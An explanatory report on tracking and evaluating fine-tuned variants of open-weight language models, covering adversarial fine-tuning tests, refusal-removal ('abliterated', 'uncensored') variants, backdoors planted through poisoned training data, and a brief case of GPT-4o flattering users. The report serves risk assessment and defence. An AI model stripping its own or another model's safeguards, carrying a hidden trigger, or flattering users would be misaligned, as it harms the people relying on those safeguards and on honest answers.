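# Monitoring and evaluating the fine-tuned variants of openly released AI models

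## What a variant of a released model is, and why the release test does not cover it

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To produce a reply, a computer combines these numbers with the user's text. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and alter it. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude's weights private and answers customers' requests over the internet.

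People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and Meta also attaches licence conditions to Llama. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models with everything published and no restriction on use. The weights are public only at the three most open levels.

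Most published weights are hosted on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. Each upload has its own page, with the files and usually a model card, a text that describes the model and can name the model it came from.

A variant is a model made by altering a released model, which is called its parent. Variants can have variants of their own, so a family can span several generations, all descended from the original release (the root).

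### Five ways to make a variant

The oldest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, such as legal drafts or text in a language the parent handles badly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It is expensive mainly because the hardware must have enough memory to hold the weights, a gradient for each one, and the training algorithm's running statistics, often at higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the requirement at about ten times the hardware needed to run the same model. The result is a complete new set of weights, as large as the parent's, with nothing in it to distinguish the changes from the original.

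Adapters avoid most of that expense. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each of the parent's weight matrices W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The model then calculates with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The saving comes from the shapes. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) B and A together hold 131,072. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, Thinking Machines Lab counts about three million in an adapter of rank 1. Its experiments found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and fall behind once the data exceed what the adapter can store. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing those experiments, gives the computing cost as roughly 67% of full fine-tuning.

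An adapter consists of a small weights file and a configuration file named adapter_config.json, and it does nothing without its parent model. A server can keep one copy of the parent in memory and apply many adapters to it, so a variant may exist as a whole model only while it is running. The variant's maker can also merge the adapter into the parent and upload the result as a full-size model. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching guide, advises beginners to publish the adapter alone and to state the exact parent and revision, because an adapter trained on one revision may not work on another.

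A merge combines the weights of two or more parent models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. The parents must have compatible architectures, but merging needs no training run or data. The result is again a full-size file. (Practitioners also use "merged" for a different operation, folding an adapter into its parent.) Merges are considerably rarer on Hugging Face than the other kinds of variant, according to Laufer and colleagues.

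Another kind of variant, the quantized copy, stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about four at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. Whoever makes the copy usually wants the model's behaviour to stay the same, but rounding shifts the weights slightly. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting quantized copies, such as those in the GGUF file format, on a separate page that links to the original.

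Finally, direct weight editing changes chosen weights by calculation, without a training run, and can take little more compute than running the model. Researchers have used it to alter particular facts a model has learned. Others use it to produce refusal-removed variants, which no longer decline harmful requests and are often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". An edited model has the same size and layout as its parent. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations between a model and its parent (finetune, adapter, merge, quantized), so an edited model has to go under one of those or under none.

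### One family: Granite 3.1

In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues took, for example, the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 spanned five generations and consisted of the model IBM published and 146 variants. Eighteen of the variants were made directly from IBM's release, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization.

Only two of the eighteen direct children had offspring, and both were fine-tunes. The remaining 128 variants, close to nine in ten, descend from IBM's model through one of these two, so IBM would have missed them even if it had examined every direct child of its release. The count is a minimum, because the tree includes only public models whose uploaders declared a parent.

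### What a test result is about

A safety evaluation runs one set of weights on chosen prompts or tasks under chosen settings and scores the output. If the weights change, that score is only a forecast of how the new weights would perform. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) illustrates this with a released model that passes its evaluation but some of whose derivatives would have failed. No mechanism ensures that anyone tests the derivatives before people use them, and the gap between what the developer evaluated and what people run widens with each generation of derivatives.

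A released model's test results can be a very poor guide to how a variant will behave, even when the change is small or well meant. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two medical fine-tunes from the same Llama family on high-risk medical questions. The general model gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time. The fine-tunes did so 4.8% and 61.2% of the time, which nobody could have predicted from the general model's rate.

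Toh and Jain's conclusion that an evaluation of the parent reveals little about its derivatives is too strong for some variants. A quantized copy usually stays close to its parent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first, longest phase of training, so a test of what a model knows should hold up better after the model is modified than a test of what it refuses. These are reasonable expectations, not certainties, and Casper and colleagues list quantization, along with merging and pruning (deleting weights), among the interventions known to impair safety.

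### What a hosted model has and a released one lacks

Test results for closed models also go out of date, because the company that hosts a model changes its weights from time to time. But the company knows when it has made a change, and it can test the new version before switching customers to it. It also keeps a log of how people use the model, the power to withdraw it and a way to deliver fixes, all of which a developer gives up in an open release.

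In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. If someone finds a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can only publish a better version and ask people to use it.

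Microsoft's WizardLM 2, released in 2024, was itself a variant. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes the larger model as a fine-tune of Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM 2, realized that they had skipped a required toxicity test, and deleted it a few hours later. By then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that cutting off downloads can still slow a model's spread, even though nobody can undo its release.

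Developers also have only weak ways to repair a model after releasing it. On Hugging Face, a developer can fill in a field called new_version, which adds a link to the newer model on the old model's page. This does not change the copies people have already downloaded or the variants they have made from them. A licence does not make up for the missing log either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that even where a use policy is legally enforceable, the developer often has no practical way to detect violations.

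Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this can override the models' safeguards too. But the company runs the training on its own machines, so it can inspect the resulting model and cut the customer off.

### Safeguards, capabilities and hidden behaviour

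"Is this variant safe?" runs together three questions that need different tests.

One reason the release test does not cover a variant is that the variant may have weaker safeguards, chiefly the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A variant's maker can remove these safeguards on purpose or weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues report that harmless, commonly used training data can degrade them, and *SafeGene (2026)* found that ordinary task fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from about 32% to 40% across five model families. Filters that a developer ships alongside the weights give no lasting protection, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

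Much fine-tuning aims to raise a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do at its best, so a variant may exceed what the developer measured at release. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a few examples, together with longer reasoning, raised models' performance well above what was advertised. It is worse when a gain in capability coincides with a loss of safeguards, which can happen. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that fine-tuning could make unsafe answers more specific and more useful as instructions.

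Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. A backdoor is a response trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees only ordinary behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to plant one. Open-weight models often pass through many developers, and Casper and colleagues warn that a long supply chain gives any one of them an opportunity to insert a backdoor. In a family structured like Granite's, a backdoor in one of the two fine-tunes that others built on could reach dozens of later models without their makers knowing.

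Most variants are nothing to worry about. People make them to run a model on cheap hardware, to keep patients' records on a hospital's own computers, or to serve a language that large developers have neglected. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, a small share of a hub with nearly two million models of all kinds. The small share is not very reassuring, because one such upload can supply a great many people, who only need to know where to download it. Other variants lose safeguards by accident and are not labelled as unsafe. The medical fine-tune with the 61.2% rate, for example, was presumably meant to help doctors.

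Keeping track of variants involves several tasks that build on one another. Before release, the developer can test the parent for what its variants could do. After the weights are released, someone has to count the variants, identify each one's parent, screen them all from their files with little compute, and choose some to test properly against their parents. Because many copies run outside the hubs, someone also has to look for them in use. A host or developer then has to act on the findings. The remaining questions are who should do this work and how many variants a monitoring regime could realistically cover.

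## Testing the parent before release for what its variants could do

Developers can use a worst-case fine-tuning test to try to establish, before release, that none of a model's variants would be dangerous. If they could establish this, monitoring the variants afterwards would matter much less. Evaluators fine-tune the parent towards a chosen harm, as a hostile modifier would, but with better resources than most people have, and measure what the result can do. If it falls short of a dangerous level, other people's variants should too, since most of their makers have less money and no wish to cause harm.

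### The steps and the decision rule

The evaluators first choose a harm that a capable model might seriously contribute to, such as making a biological weapon. They train the model to stop refusing and to get better at the relevant work, using the best data, tools and methods they have. Then they test it on the skills involved and run the same tests on models that are already available.

Tests of the parent model before release have to imitate a strong modifier. Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but they can download models that others have modified. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort potential modifiers into four tiers, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's.

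Suppose S is the highest score that the evaluators get from any version they make, T is the score at which they would consider a model dangerous, and B is the best score among open-weight models that people can already download. The rule is to release the model only if

S < T, and S − B is small.

Requiring S < T limits the absolute risk, while S − B estimates the marginal risk, the danger that this release adds to what is already available. Real decisions are less mechanical because no single test score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Tse and colleagues state the rule in words. They would allow a full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the parent and its modified versions, including uncensored ones.

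### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether adversaries could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. "High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

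In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, using the same software used to train OpenAI's own reasoning models. Training the model to stop refusing cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without reducing its general capabilities.

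They then trained the model separately for each domain. For biology, they combined public, internal and purpose-built datasets and trained the model to search the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. They left out a third domain in the Preparedness Framework, AI that speeds up AI research, because they judged the model far from the High level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

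The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below High. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data for that skill. It scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points below o3 on tacit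 knowledge, perhaps because its figure is for another version of the model.) On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model's average was similar to o3's and about three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers tried several other ways to improve performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but would expose one working on a live system.

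OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Much of the capability the test found was therefore already in the weights, and an ordinary release test would have missed it because the model declined to answer. The cybersecurity result looks less likely to hold. The model failed mainly because its general skills were weak. It misjudged time limits, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches, and developers everywhere are working on those skills for commercial reasons.

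### Removing the safeguards from many models

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's test. But removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer resources than adding to its capabilities, and two public toolkits automate the removal.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They estimate its effective dangerous capability, E, as

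E = A × C

where A is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, and C is its compliance rate on openly harmful requests. The safety gap is E after the safeguards have gone, minus E before.

In the Llama 3 family, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, E would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, E was below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the intact models would have had no sign that the larger ones could become more dangerous. The Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

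E is a rough measure. It rests on the assumption that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. Guessing also earns about 25% on four-option questions, which inflates E, especially for weak models. Still, these flaws do not easily explain the direction of the result. Developers also can't count on tampering to ruin the model. Fine-tuning the safeguards away usually lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but editing the weights directly left it about the same.

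Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how reliably tampering removes a model's safeguards. They applied nine kinds of tampering, two of which were harmless fine-tuning, to 21 models of up to eight billion parameters. They tried 40 configurations of each kind on each model, for a total of more than 7,500 runs. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

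They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced one that complied readily but would be little help to a criminal, because its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering. The ordinary models of seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, though less. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so larger models were no safer. When testing a model before release, it therefore makes sense to assume that some variant will have no refusals left, and to focus on what the model can do without them.

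Developers have tried to limit how far a variant can drift by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, since a model cannot reproduce what it never learned. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences available, and Casper and colleagues find that it works better for whole scientific domains than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues detected no substantial effect when they compared it with o4-mini, which had the full amount. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Scale AI describes research on Evo 2, an open-weight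 biology model, in which common techniques recovered harmful knowledge despite filtering. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied while it is running. Another approach, tamper-resistant training, aims to make safeguards hard to train away. In TamperBench, a Llama model hardened with one such method, TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Most of the other methods made little difference to the harm that deliberate tampering could produce.

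### How many developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers disclose. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 2025, counting only those that had released a foundation model that year. They then read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model or model family. These models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 3.3.

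Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with a tampering test. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release, or any provenance measure, such as a mark in the weights to help identify the model's descendants.

Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Meta, for example, has said that it assesses its models for chemical and biological risks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that it had published neither the methods nor the results. An unpublished test is not much better than none for people tracking variants, because they can't use it to tell which model families deserve attention.

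At least one more developer, Thinking Machines, has since reported a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's adversarial fine-tuning of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company also brought in outside testers, including FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. In each area, they found either no capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, or safeguards no weaker than those of existing open-weight models. The comparison of safeguards is not worth much, because all the models studied in TamperBench could lose theirs.

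Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners to examine, then widened access through the company's own service, and published the weights only once the safety evaluations were complete. In their framework, worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open release.

### Whether the result holds for every variant

The worst-case score, S, is the highest that one team reached, and the true maximum across all possible changes to the weights could be higher. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what modifiers could extract than ordinary testing does, but it gives an upper bound only if the evaluators did better than every later modifier will.

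An experiment in TamperBench shows how much the evaluators' effort can matter. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a mild form of harmful fine-tuning. This lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and an evaluator who stopped there would have declared the model safe. But the score was at least 0.82 under full-strength fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe a similar discrepancy across the field, where inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but independent teams have defeated even the best ones within several hundred training steps.

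This objection applies much less to OpenAI's study than to most. OpenAI used training methods that few outsiders could match and had a larger budget than nearly everyone who uploads a variant to Hugging Face. Its estimate of what those people could do is probably sound. The estimate is less reliable for a rival laboratory or a government, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge where a determined modifier could do better.

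A modifier could have better data than OpenAI used in its tests. OpenAI's training sets for those tests were fairly small, and the cybersecurity set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, so a modifier with a private collection of such flaws would start with an advantage. Further training on the material that OpenAI had filtered out might also add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not, although the comparison with o4-mini gives some reason to doubt that this would be easy.

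The software around a model also affects what it can do. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a browser or a terminal and little else, but they cite work in which more elaborate software, which delegated subtasks to other copies of a model, improved performance at hacking. Such improvements can make every existing copy of a model more capable without changing its weights.

Merging poses a different problem, because the evaluators may never have examined the other parent model. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied merging, quantization or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

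Tests done before release also become outdated, because the weights stay public while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. OpenAI could test gpt-oss only against the methods available in 2025, but someone can fine-tune the same weights in 2028 with whatever methods exist by then.

Even a perfect bound would cover only the harms the evaluators chose to measure. OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity, and neither test would have caught the medical fine-tune that gave unsafe answers 61.2% of the time. Testing the parent also cannot reveal a backdoor that somebody later adds to a variant.

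### Comparing the release with what is already available

Developers can answer much of this by pointing out that they do not need an exact limit to make a sensible decision. Comparing a model's risk with that of models already available is more reliable than estimating its absolute risk. If someone found a training method that made gpt-oss far more dangerous, the same method would probably work on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, so the release of gpt-oss would still have added little risk.

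Wallace and colleagues' comparison also errs on the cautious side. They fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it tools, but did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. This probably makes B too low and so overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

Marginal comparisons let small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases scores two points above the best model before it, all ten pass, yet together they raise the level by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and conclude that developers must also consider absolute risk, but that is what a worst-case test can establish least firmly.

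The baseline also changes over time. In August 2025, o3 was a reasonable proxy for the most an adversary could get from a closed model. By October 2026, Moonshot was saying that its open-weight Kimi K3 did better than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Each strong open release raises B, which makes the next one easier to justify.

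Which models go into B also matters. Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release a model well ahead of every other open-weight model and still satisfy the rule. But the host of a closed model can act on misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Because of this difference, Tse and colleagues argue, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Comparing a release only with other open-weight models would be a stricter test and, by this argument, a better one.

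Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers test again whenever the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release change materially. When someone else makes a variant, the only way to discover that it exceeds the estimate made before release is to find it and test it.

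## Counting the published variants

Nobody has to register a variant, so anyone who wants to find and test variants must first make a list of them. Hugging Face has a programming interface (API) through which a script can request the site's records, so making a complete list of its public uploads is fairly easy. The list is much less reliable for identifying which uploads are variants and which of those lack safeguards.

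### Building the list

Laufer and colleagues built their dataset in two stages. The Hugging Face API returns at most 1,000 models per request, so they made repeated requests to collect the metadata for all 1.86 million models, including each model's name, task, upload date, download count and tags. They then fetched the model cards, which took a separate request for each model. The metadata came to about 500 megabytes, and the whole dataset to about 10 gigabytes. Upload dates are reliable only from 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began recording them. All older models carry that date.

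The next step is to link each model to its parent, which is listed in a tag beginning with "base_model". The tag can also give the type of change, such as fine-tuning. Drawing an arrow from each parent to every model whose tag lists it produces a set of family trees, and following the arrows backwards from a variant leads to its root.

Merges complicate this because they have several parents. In some of their analyses for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) credited a variant's downloads to its root. Where a model listed several parents, they followed only the first, according to a revised version of the paper. A merge of models from two families therefore counted towards only one.

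Duplicates are easy to remove when several searches return the same page, because each page has a unique name, but harder when people upload the same model many times in different formats. By August 2026 the hub held 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to the GGUF format, only 54 of them published by Qwen's own team, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face. Whether to count these as 28,531 variants depends on the purpose. Someone choosing models to test might treat a fine-tune and its conversions as one model, at least at first, but a host that wants to remove the fine-tune has to find every copy.

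Hugging Face metadata don't reliably identify quantized copies either. No single field marks a model as quantized, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit".

Names are also the usual fallback for assigning a model to a family. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a census of models with weakened or removed safeguards, put a model in the Mistral family if "Mistral" appeared in its name or tags. Names can mislead, however. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched for adapters by the name of a parent model and drew 80 results at random, 40 from each of two families. Of the adapters that would load, 66% were for a different parent from the one in the search. Some were for another version of the same model, so a name search may find the right family but the wrong parent.

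### How many models and variants there are

Any total is soon out of date. Laufer and colleagues' count of 1.86 million dates from 2025. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives 2.9 million for July 2026, The AI Wire gives 2.96 million for August, and Hugging Face's documentation now gives over three million. According to AI World, the first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second took 335.

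The August total was up from 2.43 million, a figure apparently from the start of the year. The total grew by about 2,500 models a day, slightly slower than the 3,000 a day at which the second million were added. At this rate, a complete list would be missing about 17,000 models after a week.

These totals include image and speech models, and both roots and variants. The simplest way to count the variants is to count models with a declared parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found a base_model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. The tag is optional, so this count is better read as a minimum.

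The size of a model family depends heavily on which models are counted as variants. In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name. Its August report counted 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, which ranked second, according to Constellation Research. The broader definition therefore added roughly 87,000 models to Qwen's spring count, more than Google's total in August.

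The mix of variants looks different when measured by downloads instead of uploads. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to examine the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in any week from June 2020 to August 2025. Supervised fine-tunes, trained on examples of the desired output, received 21% of these models' downloads. Models with continued pretraining (further training on a large body of general data) received 16%, and quantized copies 4%. About 7% of the downloads went to models modified at least twice. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which reports these figures, also shows that the share for models using quantization rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

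The sample contains only popular models, so it is a poor guide to the typical upload. But it shows that the companies that train models no longer control much of the models' distribution. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

### Models that name no parent

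Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, which agrees with the 29.6% from the licence audit. About 70% therefore name no parent, though some of these have none to name because their developers trained them from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same paper when they write that over 60% of models document no parent, but the paper's 60% refers to models with no documentation at all.

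The 60% figure is doubtful even as a measure of missing documentation, since Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models. An earlier study, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), probably explains the difference. In that study, 36% of about 800,000 models had no card, close to the 33% implied by Laufer and colleagues' result. The total reached about 60% only after the researchers added models whose cards gave no useful information about their origin.

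They also found that many of the remaining cards named only the root. After reading 500 cards, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. That would be at most 165,000 models, or about a fifth of the total.

When developers list the root model as a variant's parent, instead of the model they fine-tuned, the variant appears in the right family but the record omits the generations in between. If all the later descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 had been listed this way, the family tree would have shown only two generations, and the two fine-tunes from which most of the family descends would have looked no more important than the rest.

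Documentation also tends to get worse from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards become shorter and use more templates and automatically generated text. Licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, or to copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, tend to be ancestors of models marked with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Some of these changes depart from the parent's terms, so users cannot rely on the licence on a variant's page to know what they may do with it.

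Training data are the worst documented of all. Only 7.1% of the models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* list a training dataset, so an inventory usually can't show whether a variant was trained on medical notes or on harmful instructions. An unlisted parent model is easier to identify, because the variant's weights contain evidence of which model it came from.

### Counting the refusal-removed variants

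The metadata have no field for missing safeguards, so researchers search for words that uploaders use to advertise their absence. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unfilter", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay". A script ran a separate search for each term, removed duplicates, and downloaded the metadata for the rest. Sokhansanj then excluded image generators, speech models and classifiers, but kept ambiguous cases.

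On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories (model pages with their files) from 1,303 accounts, less than half a percent of the hub. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

The top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and served 85.8% of the downloads. The top five served 60.6%. The abstract attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone served far more. The largest account, mradermacher, hosted 1,593 repositories and served 21.5% of the downloads.

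Several of these large accounts specialise in converting models to other formats, so they may not have removed the refusals themselves. More than half of the repositories contain files in GGUF, one such format. The number of separately altered models is therefore probably well below 8,608.

The search terms also matched models whose safeguards nobody has removed. A "roleplay" model plays characters in interactive fiction, and its maker may have left its refusals intact. "Unsafe" could match a model trained to detect unsafe requests. Because the search included model cards, a routine warning that a model might produce unsafe text could also trigger a match. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models, but chose ones that appeared to have been modified, so the results can't show how many of the other 8,588 were false matches.

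The search misses other refusal-removed models. Two of the 20 tested models have none of the search terms in their names, so the script must have found them through their tags or cards. If their makers had left those blank, the script would have missed them. It would also miss any model that lost its safeguards by accident, because its maker would have had no reason to use the search terms.

Other people have published quite different totals. Casper (2025) described a search that anyone can repeat on the hub's website in a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. In a story carried by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the US broadcaster NPR counted models labelled with one particular method of refusal removal. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reported on a *Financial Times* investigation into one tool that automates the removal.

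| Count | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models matching any of 18 terms | Sokhansanj |
| About 7,000 | November 2025 | Search results for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | Casper |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | WXXI News |
| Over 3,500 | May 2026 | Models made with one tool | The Insider |

The counts get smaller down the table because the definition gets narrower, not because the number of these models is falling. Casper used two of Sokhansanj's 18 terms, and the NPR story covers only one of Casper's two. The 3,500 figure comes from the tool's developer and overlaps with the other counts to an unknown extent, since people can label their models however they like.

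Only the NPR story uses a single label to compare counts over time, reporting about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 in 2026. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods, so part of this tenfold rise may come from uploaders who would once have written "uncensored" switching to the newer word and method. The counts indicate that several thousand uploads advertise missing safeguards, but none of them measures how many models have been tested and found to comply with harmful requests.

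### What a download count measures

The download figure on a model's page is not a count of its users. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the standard field covers only the previous 30 days. It counts requests to the server for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, and includes automated requests and repeat visits by the same person. Some software fetches a model every time its programmers run their tests. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models that automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small model hardly anyone uses.

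Automated repeat downloads can greatly inflate download counts. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search. Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user, model and day, found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. The periods differ, but one small model probably could not come so close to that total unless most of its downloads were automated repeats.

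Longpre and colleagues also exclude downloads of models more than a year old from their main analysis, to reduce the effect of old software. This is reasonable for measuring popularity but risky for tracking harm, because a two-year-old variant without refusals still answers harmful requests.

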